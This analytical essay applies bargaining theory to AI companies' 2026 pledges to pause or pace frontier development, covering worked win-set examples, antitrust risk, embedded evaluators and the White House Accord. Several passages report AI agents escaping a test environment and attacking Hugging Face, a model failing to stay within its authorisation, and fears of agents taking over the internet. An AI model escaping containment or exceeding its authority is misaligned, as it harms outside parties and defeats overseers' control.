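|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 to 10 months |
| Investors | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 4 months |
| Compute supplier | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 6 months |

The staff have a high r because they would rather leave or speak out than accept a token pause. A one-month pause is worth only 5.5 to them (6 − 0.5), while pauses of two months (12 − 2) and ten months (60 − 50) are each worth exactly 10. Investors break even at four months (8 − 8) and the supplier at six months (18 − 18).

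If all three must consent, the win-set runs from two to four months. The staff determine the minimum and the investors the maximum, so the leader cannot win everybody over by only weakening or only strengthening the pledge. President Wilson had the same difficulty in 1919, when some Americans opposed the Treaty of Versailles as too harsh on the defeated countries and others opposed it as too lenient. The rival's constituencies would accept three to eight months, so only a pause of three to four months is acceptable to both companies.

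If the consent of any two groups were enough for ratification, the company could accept any pause of up to six months, because the staff and the supplier could agree to five or six months without the investors. A company with plenty of cash is in roughly this position until the money runs out.

The range also changes if investors begin to fear that, without a deal, Congress will impose a harsh law. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance of a law worth −25 to them. Having no deal is then worth −2.5 to them instead of 0, so they will accept a loss of up to 2.5 and their limit rises to five months (10 − 12.5 = −2.5).

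Investors had some grounds for such a fear in the autumn of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a ban on superintelligent AI, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the emerging rules, describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits and a way to shut down dangerous systems. But Congress had passed none of them by late November, the Trump administration preferred voluntary measures, and a bill that investors expect to fail hardly changes r.

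The leader could also get investors to accept five months with a side payment worth 2.5. Giving the same amount to the compute supplier would be useless because it already accepts five months.

### Conditional and unilateral pledges

The example so far assumes that the rival pauses too. If the company pauses alone, the rival can use the time to take its customers, and the pause costs investors more. If their b rises from 0.5 to 2 and everything else in the table stays the same, investors accept at most one month (2 − 2 = 0). The staff still want at least two, so no pledge can pass. Even the fear of a harsh law would raise the investors' limit only to about 1.7 months. They would accept two months only if they valued having no agreement at −4 or lower.

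A conditional pledge avoids this problem. Suppose the leader asks investors to approve a three-month pause that begins only if the rival pauses as well. If the rival refuses, there is no pause and the investors lose nothing. If the rival agrees, the investors gain 1.5 (6 − 4.5). They can therefore approve the pledge without knowing what the rival will do.

Putnam calls a deal of this kind synergistic linkage. His example is a country where most people oppose ending controls on oil prices, but some of them would accept it in return for more export jobs. The country can't create those jobs by itself, because they depend on demand abroad. A negotiator who persuades other governments to stimulate their economies can offer the jobs and win the vote without changing anyone's preferences. Similarly, an AI company can't make a rival slow down by itself, but its leader may be able to negotiate a promise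 from the rival to do so.

This works only if investors believe the promise. Let q be their estimate of the chance that the rival secretly carries on training. Their expected value of b is then 0.5 + 1.5q, and the longest pause they accept is 2/(0.5 + 1.5q) months. At q = 0 this is four months, as before. At q = 1/9 it is three, the shortest pause that the rival's side will accept. If investors put the chance of cheating above one in nine, the companies cannot agree, even if both leaders are sincere. Outside inspection can therefore enlarge a win-set by lowering q, even if nobody's preferences change.

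Staff who want more caution have a reason to distrust conditional pledges. A joint three-month pause is worth 13.5 to them (18 − 4.5), but they get no pause if the rival refuses. If they can still protest after a refusal, they lose nothing by waiting. But if public attention has moved on and protest has become useless, they risk giving up something worth 10, so they should accept only if they think the rival is at least 74 per cent likely to join (10/13.5). This threshold quantifies the complaint in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic's conditional pledge would never have to be kept.

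Conditions also give the leader a way out. If he promises to slow down only when every major rival does, Zuckerberg's refusal releases him. The pledge never came into force, so he has not defected, voluntarily or involuntarily. Escaping the pledge is easiest when his own company decides whether its rivals have slowed enough. A leader who wanted others to rely on his pledge would name the rivals that have to join, a deadline for joining, and an outsider to judge whether they have.

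Conditions are not always necessary. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam thinks the governments very probably would not have adopted these policies on the same scale or timetable without the deal. The text had no clause to protect one country if another broke its word, and the Germans and Japanese carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted on his. He still kept his promise, because breaking it would have hurt him at home and abroad.

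This may be partly because governments expect to deal with each other again, which makes cheating less tempting. AI companies also deal with each other repeatedly. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. An investor who thinks the first company to do so will leave the rest far behind may not expect another round, and will want the conditions in writing.

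### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised and did

The most far-reaching conditional pledge by an AI company is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

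This pledge would be much harder to ratify than any pause. When a pause ends, the company resumes its business, whereas under the Charter it would give up the race and help a competitor. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory without outside shareholders, so few people stood to lose money from the clause. By 2026 investors had paid for a share of its future profits, and many employees owned shares as well. The researchers would also have to work for a rival's success, and nobody can force them to do that well.

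The Charter gives OpenAI several ways to avoid acting on its pledge. OpenAI would decide whether the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success. It could also fail to agree terms with the rival. The pledge was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Altman did not repeat it in *Our principles* (2026), published that April. He wrote instead that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This statement doesn't specify what would trigger such a period, and it commits OpenAI to no particular action. Investors and researchers can easily accept it because each group can imagine a different kind of pause.

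Altman made a more concrete offer at an all-staff OpenAI meeting in the second week of September 2026. Ghaffary and Metz, in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, cite people familiar with the meeting as saying that the company could pace its development, perhaps together with several other AI companies, though some might refuse. According to two attendees cited in a *New York Times* report carried by The Irish Times, he said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards.

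He was speaking at Level II about a deal that did not yet exist at Level I. The offer suited both sides of a factional conflict. Employees at several companies were asking their leaders to pause, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown shared with rivals would give the employees some of what they wanted at a lower cost to investors. But neither report says how long the slowdown would last, which rivals it would include or how anyone would test whether they had slowed down, so nobody at the meeting had a specific agreement to accept or refuse. Within days Amodei published his proposals for pacing, and Altman supported them. Altman then wrote that AI progress should be slower than it could be, and that safety measures such as monitoring were worth their "significant costs".

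Both companies had meanwhile stopped some work unilaterally. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports Altman's statement that OpenAI had paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its test systems. CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reports that in August the company paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. At the end of that month Anthropic announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks.

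A second escape in September led OpenAI to pause training again. This time it gave no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

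The short pauses do not show that investors or staff would have refused longer ones, because a pause reveals only one of the pledges in a win-set. In the worked example, investors would accept a unilateral pause of two weeks whether their limit was one month or four months. OpenAI's August pause also had a limited purpose, and the time it takes to repair a test environment is weak evidence of how long people would wait for something more ambitious.

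The example may be too strict in assuming that staff must either accept a token pause for good or reject it. After OpenAI's two-week pause, employees at several companies kept urging their leaders to stop until they had proper safeguards. If staff can take a short pause and keep asking for a longer one, they lose less by accepting it, and their r falls. At r = 5 they would accept one month, which investors would also barely accept from a company pausing alone, so short unilateral pauses are possible even where longer ones are not.

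Shelving the release probably cost OpenAI more revenue than a pause in training, because the company could not sell the model. But a model that exceeded its authority could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away, so investors may have wanted to wait. We can't tell from OpenAI's decision whether investors would give up the income from a model that seemed safe.

It would be more informative if a leader proposed a longer pause and someone with a veto refused it, or if he cut a pause short after objections from his own side. Putnam notes that a negotiator may submit a trial agreement for ratification to show that it will fail.

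### When the law forbids an agreement both sides would accept

Altman said in July that any agreement to pace AI development must not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs". An agreement to develop AI more slowly could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. If competitors simply agree to produce less, a court can treat the agreement as illegal in itself and not consider its purpose. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement in the first category.

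Even under the rule of reason, courts may give safety little weight. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reads that decision as arguably preventing courts from accepting less competition in exchange for other social benefits. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects them as restrictions necessary to a legitimate collaboration.

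On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini brought a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed on a slowdown when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

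Antitrust law therefore discourages the kind of pledge that is easiest to ratify. Investors in the worked example reject a unilateral pause because it costs too much, although it carries little antitrust risk. They accept a joint pause, but a court might make the company pay three times its customers' losses for it. A conditional offer, such as "We will slow down if you do", also reassures investors, but a rival's public acceptance of it could help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

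Suppose everyone's opinion of the pause itself stays the same, but investors now expect a joint pause to cost them 1.5 in legal bills and damages, whatever its length. They would then accept only pauses of one to three months. The staff want at least two months and the rival's side at least three, so only a pause of exactly three months is acceptable to all of them. If the expected cost is any higher, there is no deal, and if it is above 2, investors refuse a joint pause of any length.

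Government officials have so far offered companies only limited reassurance. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption, which sounded to him like "moat digging", or keeping new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any AI company with a concern to a meeting. He also mentioned a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies sharing information about cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. That statement covers technical warnings but does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

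Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a company's plan beforehand. Such guidance would reduce the risk of government action. Customers could still sue, although a judge might find the guidance persuasive.

Companies can exchange safety information without agreeing on how fast to develop their models, so their statements about whether they need an exemption can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that OpenAI needed no waiver for the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies, which the opening summary does not name, had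 asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Holland & Knight suggest that an agreement looks much safer if companies invest jointly in safety research and each decides its own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies could have emphasised common safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. But a company free to set its own timetable has promised its rivals nothing about speed. Investors who approved the pause because everybody else would stop would again face the cost of stopping alone. A common protocol can help only if all companies need about the same time to complete it.

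Such protocols carry their own legal risk. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they collaborated on emissions technology and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases beyond what the law required. AI companies might face a similar accusation if they treated a shared safety standard as the most any of them would do.

Congress could change the law, but the main proposal is narrow. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff want to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill. It would let one company warn another that a model had escaped its controls, but it would not protect an agreement between them to delay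 their next models.

Congress could also require every company to pause, so the companies would not need to agree with each other. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers suing the companies do not object to them asking for regulation. Investors would also have less reason to worry that a rival was continuing while their own company paused. But Congress would choose the length of the pause, and might choose one that the companies' staff and investors would not have accepted.

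## Restricting one's own freedom as bargaining leverage

A law that fixed the length of a pause would leave the companies' leaders unable to make concessions on it. Negotiators sometimes want to be in that position. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot give way may get better terms than one who can. Political scientists say that negotiators "tie their hands" when they deliberately give up the freedom to concede or retreat.

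### Schelling's argument

In Schelling's example, a buyer hopes to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that he won't go higher is unconvincing, because any buyer can say that. So he makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, he would now spend $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so it has become true that he won't go higher. A seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

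The bet works only if the buyer cannot undo it, would lose more by breaking it than he would gain, and can prove to the seller that it exists. It also fails if the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet never to take less than $18,000, because then there is no sale, although both would have been happy with $17,000.

In Putnam's theory, the need for ratification at home can give a negotiator leverage. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and Carter wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would endanger ratification. Putnam also suggests that a debtor country's leader who is weak at home should get better terms from foreign creditors than one who is secure. Experienced negotiators expect to hear about such constraints, and some insist that their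 counterpart get his own side to give him room to negotiate before the talks begin.

### How leverage changes the length of a pause

The invented company from the worked example can agree with its rival on a pause of three to four months, because its staff accept two to ten months, its investors accept up to four, and the rival's side accepts three to eight. If the rival's leader wants the shortest pause he can get and the company's leader has no way to resist, they will settle on three months.

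Now suppose other employers begin to offer the staff good jobs in safety research, which makes quitting in protest more attractive. The value the staff put on no agreement, r, rises from 10 to 16. They now accept only pauses of four to eight months, since four months is worth 16 to them (24 − 8) and so is eight (48 − 32). The investors still accept at most four months, so the only possible pause is exactly four months. The company's leader can truthfully tell the rival that his staff would reject three months.

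If r rises further, to 17.5, the staff accept only five to seven months, but the investors refuse anything over four, so no pledge can pass.

The example follows the sequence in Putnam's figure, where a side that keeps raising its minimum first gets better terms and then causes deadlock. The staff's minimum rises from two months to four and then to five. Unlike in the figure, the staff run into a limit set by their own company's investors, while the rival would have accepted five months.

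A small increase in r would have achieved nothing, because at r = 13.5 the staff's minimum is three months, which the rival's side already required. Staff who exaggerate also take a risk. If they really value no agreement at 10 but convince everyone that they value it at 17.5, they lose a four-month pause that would have been worth 16 to them.

Investors can use the same tactic to get a shorter pause. Suppose they can easily move their money to a company that has not paused, and now value having no agreement at 1.5 instead of 0. They then accept only a pause of one to three months, and the joint pause falls to exactly three months.

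| Change in the example | Staff accept | Investors accept | Possible joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 10 months | 0 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Staff's r rises to 16 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| Staff's r rises to 17.5 | 5 to 7 | 0 to 4 | None |
| Investors' r rises to 1.5 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Staff's r rises to 16 and investors' to 1.5 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 3 | None |

Internal resistance therefore gives a leader leverage in whichever direction the resisting group wants. A chief executive who says "I could never get this past my own side" might be asking a rival for a stricter pledge or excusing a weaker one.

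The tactic is also harder to use in a divided company. Putnam thinks a negotiator can point to the hardliners on his own side in a boundary conflict, where the members broadly want the same thing. In a factional conflict, the other side may have silent allies among those members. A rival who hears that the staff insist on four months can reply that the investors would be happier with three.

### Later theory and evidence

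Putnam expected his metaphor to be difficult to turn into formal theory. Keisuke Iida (1993) studied the effect of uncertainty about domestic constraints. If only the foreign negotiator is uncertain, a leader with an undemanding legislature has a reason to pretend it is demanding, and the foreign negotiator has a reason to doubt him. If the leader is uncertain too, he may sign an agreement that his own side then rejects.

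Ahmer Tarar (2001) examined negotiations in which both leaders face constraints. In these negotiations, how much a leader gains from his own constraint depends on how tight the other's is. In the worked example, a staff minimum of four months helps a leader against a rival who could accept anything from three to eight months. If the rival's investors will not go beyond three, both leaders can truthfully say they cannot move, and neither gains from it.

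James Fearon (1997) compared two ways a government can convince an opponent that it means what it says. It can sink costs by spending something it cannot recover whatever happens, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it only if it backs down, as when a president makes a public threat that voters would punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing by the commitment if they keep their word. But the risk of war is greater, because leaders who have tied their hands find it hard to retreat.

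Historical evidence is less favourable to the tactic. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, applied his ideas to a series of international negotiations. Evans concluded in the final chapter that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose, and that doing so usually failed. Leaders like to keep their freedom at home, and foreign governments often know enough about domestic politics to recognise an exaggerated constraint. The contributors chose cases to explore the theory, so the finding does not show how often the tactic works in general. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the tactic would work between AI companies, whose employees talk to each other and move between firms.

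### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time, but he believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

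Amodei proposed three steps: each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but the other two depended on people he did not control.

Unlike Schelling's buyer, who bound himself to refuse a worse deal, Amodei bound himself to do something he wanted rivals to copy. Such a promise can weaken a negotiator, because rivals who know a company will slow down anyway have less reason to slow down in return. Admitting evaluators does not have this drawback, since it takes away little of the company's lead, and it makes any later agreement easier to check.

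The essay did win one matching promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk agreed with Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

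In his November essay, Amodei described how one company's commitments can put pressure on another. When recruits tell him they joined because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a unilateral commitment can change what a rival's leader must offer his own staff. thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

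### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and their risks, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

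METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), citing the company's announcement, reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This right to comment is the part of the arrangement closest to Schelling's bet, because it gives Anthropic something to lose by hiding too much.

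In the worked example, inspection helps by convincing a company's investors that the rival is not secretly continuing to train. Evaluators at Anthropic therefore reassure OpenAI's investors, and Altman's promise to admit evaluators does more than Amodei's own promise to win over Anthropic's investors.

How much reassurance outside reviews provide depends on terms that the companies have been reluctant to give. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had recently become more open. The companies also choose their own evaluators. thezvi complains that the companies have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

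Six evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. He would still rather have the six evaluators than none. They might be enough to check a pause, since it takes fewer people to see whether a large training run has started than to judge whether a model is safe.

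### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

A separate METR study shows how much outsiders can learn about a company's speed and how much they must still take on trust. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its researchers and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3, which accounts for more than the benchmark data.

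METR thought perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though it was very unsure of the figure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and individual productivity is different from the speed of the whole company.

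The acceleration does not prove that Amodei broke his word, because his essay appeared a month into the study, the doubling describes the preceding year, and the six-week delay began only in November. But the study also covered Anthropic's public account of its progress, and METR found that the risk report the company published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An investor or rival who relied on that report would have underestimated Anthropic's speed.

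The terms of this study allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

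Schelling's buyer can prove his commitment by showing the seller his bet, and this doesn't make the house more expensive. An AI company that showed its rivals exactly how fast it was moving, and why, might help them speed up. One compromise is to let evaluators see everything and publish only their conclusions, though trust in those conclusions depends on the evaluators' reputation.

Outsiders also disagreed with Anthropic over what the evidence implied. After reading the report and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes her comment and describes the result as unsurprising. As long as the company decides whether it has crossed a threshold, a disagreement like this can embarrass it but cannot compel it to act. Earlier in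 the year, Anthropic had also changed what the policy required it to do about pausing.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might put its public purpose before a commercial opportunity. It also disclosed that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anyone who bought shares on 19 November could therefore have known about the delay that Amodei announced eleven days later.

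This disclosure has some force, because American securities law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in a prospectus. But that liability covers only accuracy. Investors could sue if the company had invented the delay, but they would have no claim if it decided in January to train twice as fast. Warning investors beforehand made a delay easier for Anthropic to keep, since shareholders can hardly complain that they weren't told, but it did not make the delay harder to abandon. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the same prospectus also describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier, and an impatient shareholder would quote that passage.

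### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean a model building its successor without human involvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law would let the government block models it considered unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.

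A law would meet Schelling's conditions better than anything a company can do alone. One of his examples is a US administration that negotiates under limits fixed by Congress, which the other side can see and the administration cannot change. Similarly, neither Amodei nor Altman could waive a statutory waiting period if his investors became impatient.

Asking for a law binds nobody, so Amodei also listed what Anthropic had already done. Its Responsible Scaling Officer now signs a risk assessment before each more powerful training run. The company is holding back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and it keeps its most sensitive models on locked-down computing clusters. The list also includes the evaluators, the reassigned staff, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can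 help with research on later ones. Amodei called these "first steps" that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time, so for now its management can reverse most of them.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | What undoing it would cost | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, within its agreement with METR | A public dispute with METR | METR's findings, and its opinion of any redactions |
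| Six-week delay | Anthropic's management | Embarrassment; the weeks already lost are gone in any case | The company's announcement, unless the evaluators confirm it |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's management | Very little, unless somebody reports it | Nothing without help from staff or evaluators |
| Holding back releases | Anthropic's management | Criticism | Any new release |
| Moving staff to safety work | Anthropic's management | Another reorganisation, and perhaps resignations | The numbers that the company gives |
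| A legal speed limit, if passed | Congress and the president | Whatever penalties the law sets | Whatever the law requires companies to report |

The entries on cost are judgements, and they depend on how much attention the public goes on paying.

In Fearon's terms, the six-week delay is mainly a sunk cost, because Anthropic gives up the time whether or not anyone follows. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to give up that much time, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would delay again. Anthropic has given up less so far by holding back releases, because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the essay.

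Amodei's two waiting periods also fit the worked example, in which investors accept a one-month pause if the company stops alone and a four-month pause if its rival stops as well. Anthropic waits 14 days by itself and would accept 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, if the law imposed the wait on everybody. The real figures may have had nothing to do with investors, since a company may simply want to test a rule on a small scale first.

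### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay. The accord asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Any signatory could stop complying without breaking the law. The accord has no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company's auditor reports to its board, so a rival would learn of a failure only if the company, its auditor or an employee made it public.

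None of the four layers restricts how fast a company may develop its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord includes controls but no delay, companies that disagree about pacing can all accept it, which helps to explain how Meta and Nvidia could sign the same text as Anthropic. Zuckerberg, who had resisted a coordinated slowdown, called the accord a significant positive step.

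The accord could still become harder to ignore. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that has publicly accepted this would find it awkward to argue later that such a law was unworkable.

### Does pacing protect incumbents?

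Some critics think Amodei wants to restrict his competitors more than himself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier companies, which can afford large legal teams, lets incumbents write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei would give officials power over AI without explaining who would restrain them. The financial commentator Ed Dowd described the push for evaluators and common standards as the work of a "House Monopoly", since open-source rivals would have to meet the same standards. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out that Anthropic first called for a slowdown days after it reportedly filed for a listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

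Others accused Anthropic of the opposite. One X user wrote that the company had missed its own schedule, presented the delay as moral restraint, and now wanted the law to make competitors wait until it caught up. The two accusations cannot both be right, because Anthropic would have to be ahead of its competitors for the first to be true and behind them for the second.

Amodei's reply lies partly in the terms he proposes, which would also apply to Anthropic. He wants the rules to be a minimum that individual states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. One would expect a company seeking protection to ask instead for a single lenient national standard and immunity from lawsuits. According to Freedom Bunker, he has also claimed that withholding the Mythos models probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

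Whether a waiting period would help the leading company would depend on how Congress drafted it. Suppose the leader finishes a model 90 days before its nearest rival finishes an equally good one. If both must wait 75 days before using their models for research, the leader keeps its 90-day advantage. If the wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier, as under Anthropic's own rule, the rival can use its model immediately, and the leader's advantage shrinks to 15 days. A start-up with few lawyers would gain nothing from this smaller gap if the other rules made it too expensive to reach the frontier. Le Pogam's objection is therefore more convincing against mandatory audits and licensed testing than against the waiting period.

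A selfish motive would not make the pledge less reliable. If investors expect pacing to protect their company's position, they have a reason to keep accepting it, and the leader is less likely to lose their support. A selfish motive would, however, make the pledge a poorer guide to what the leader would do when safety and profit conflict.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon each publicly committed to a position the other would not accept. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, but it did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the evening of 27 February to agree.

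In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the request. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he would not give up the two exceptions because he considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in either use but wanted permission for "all lawful purposes", and that it would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions.

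Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed about who would decide in future, and hardly at all about what the military was going to do. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected any government mission. The power to decide is harder to divide in a compromise than a number of months.

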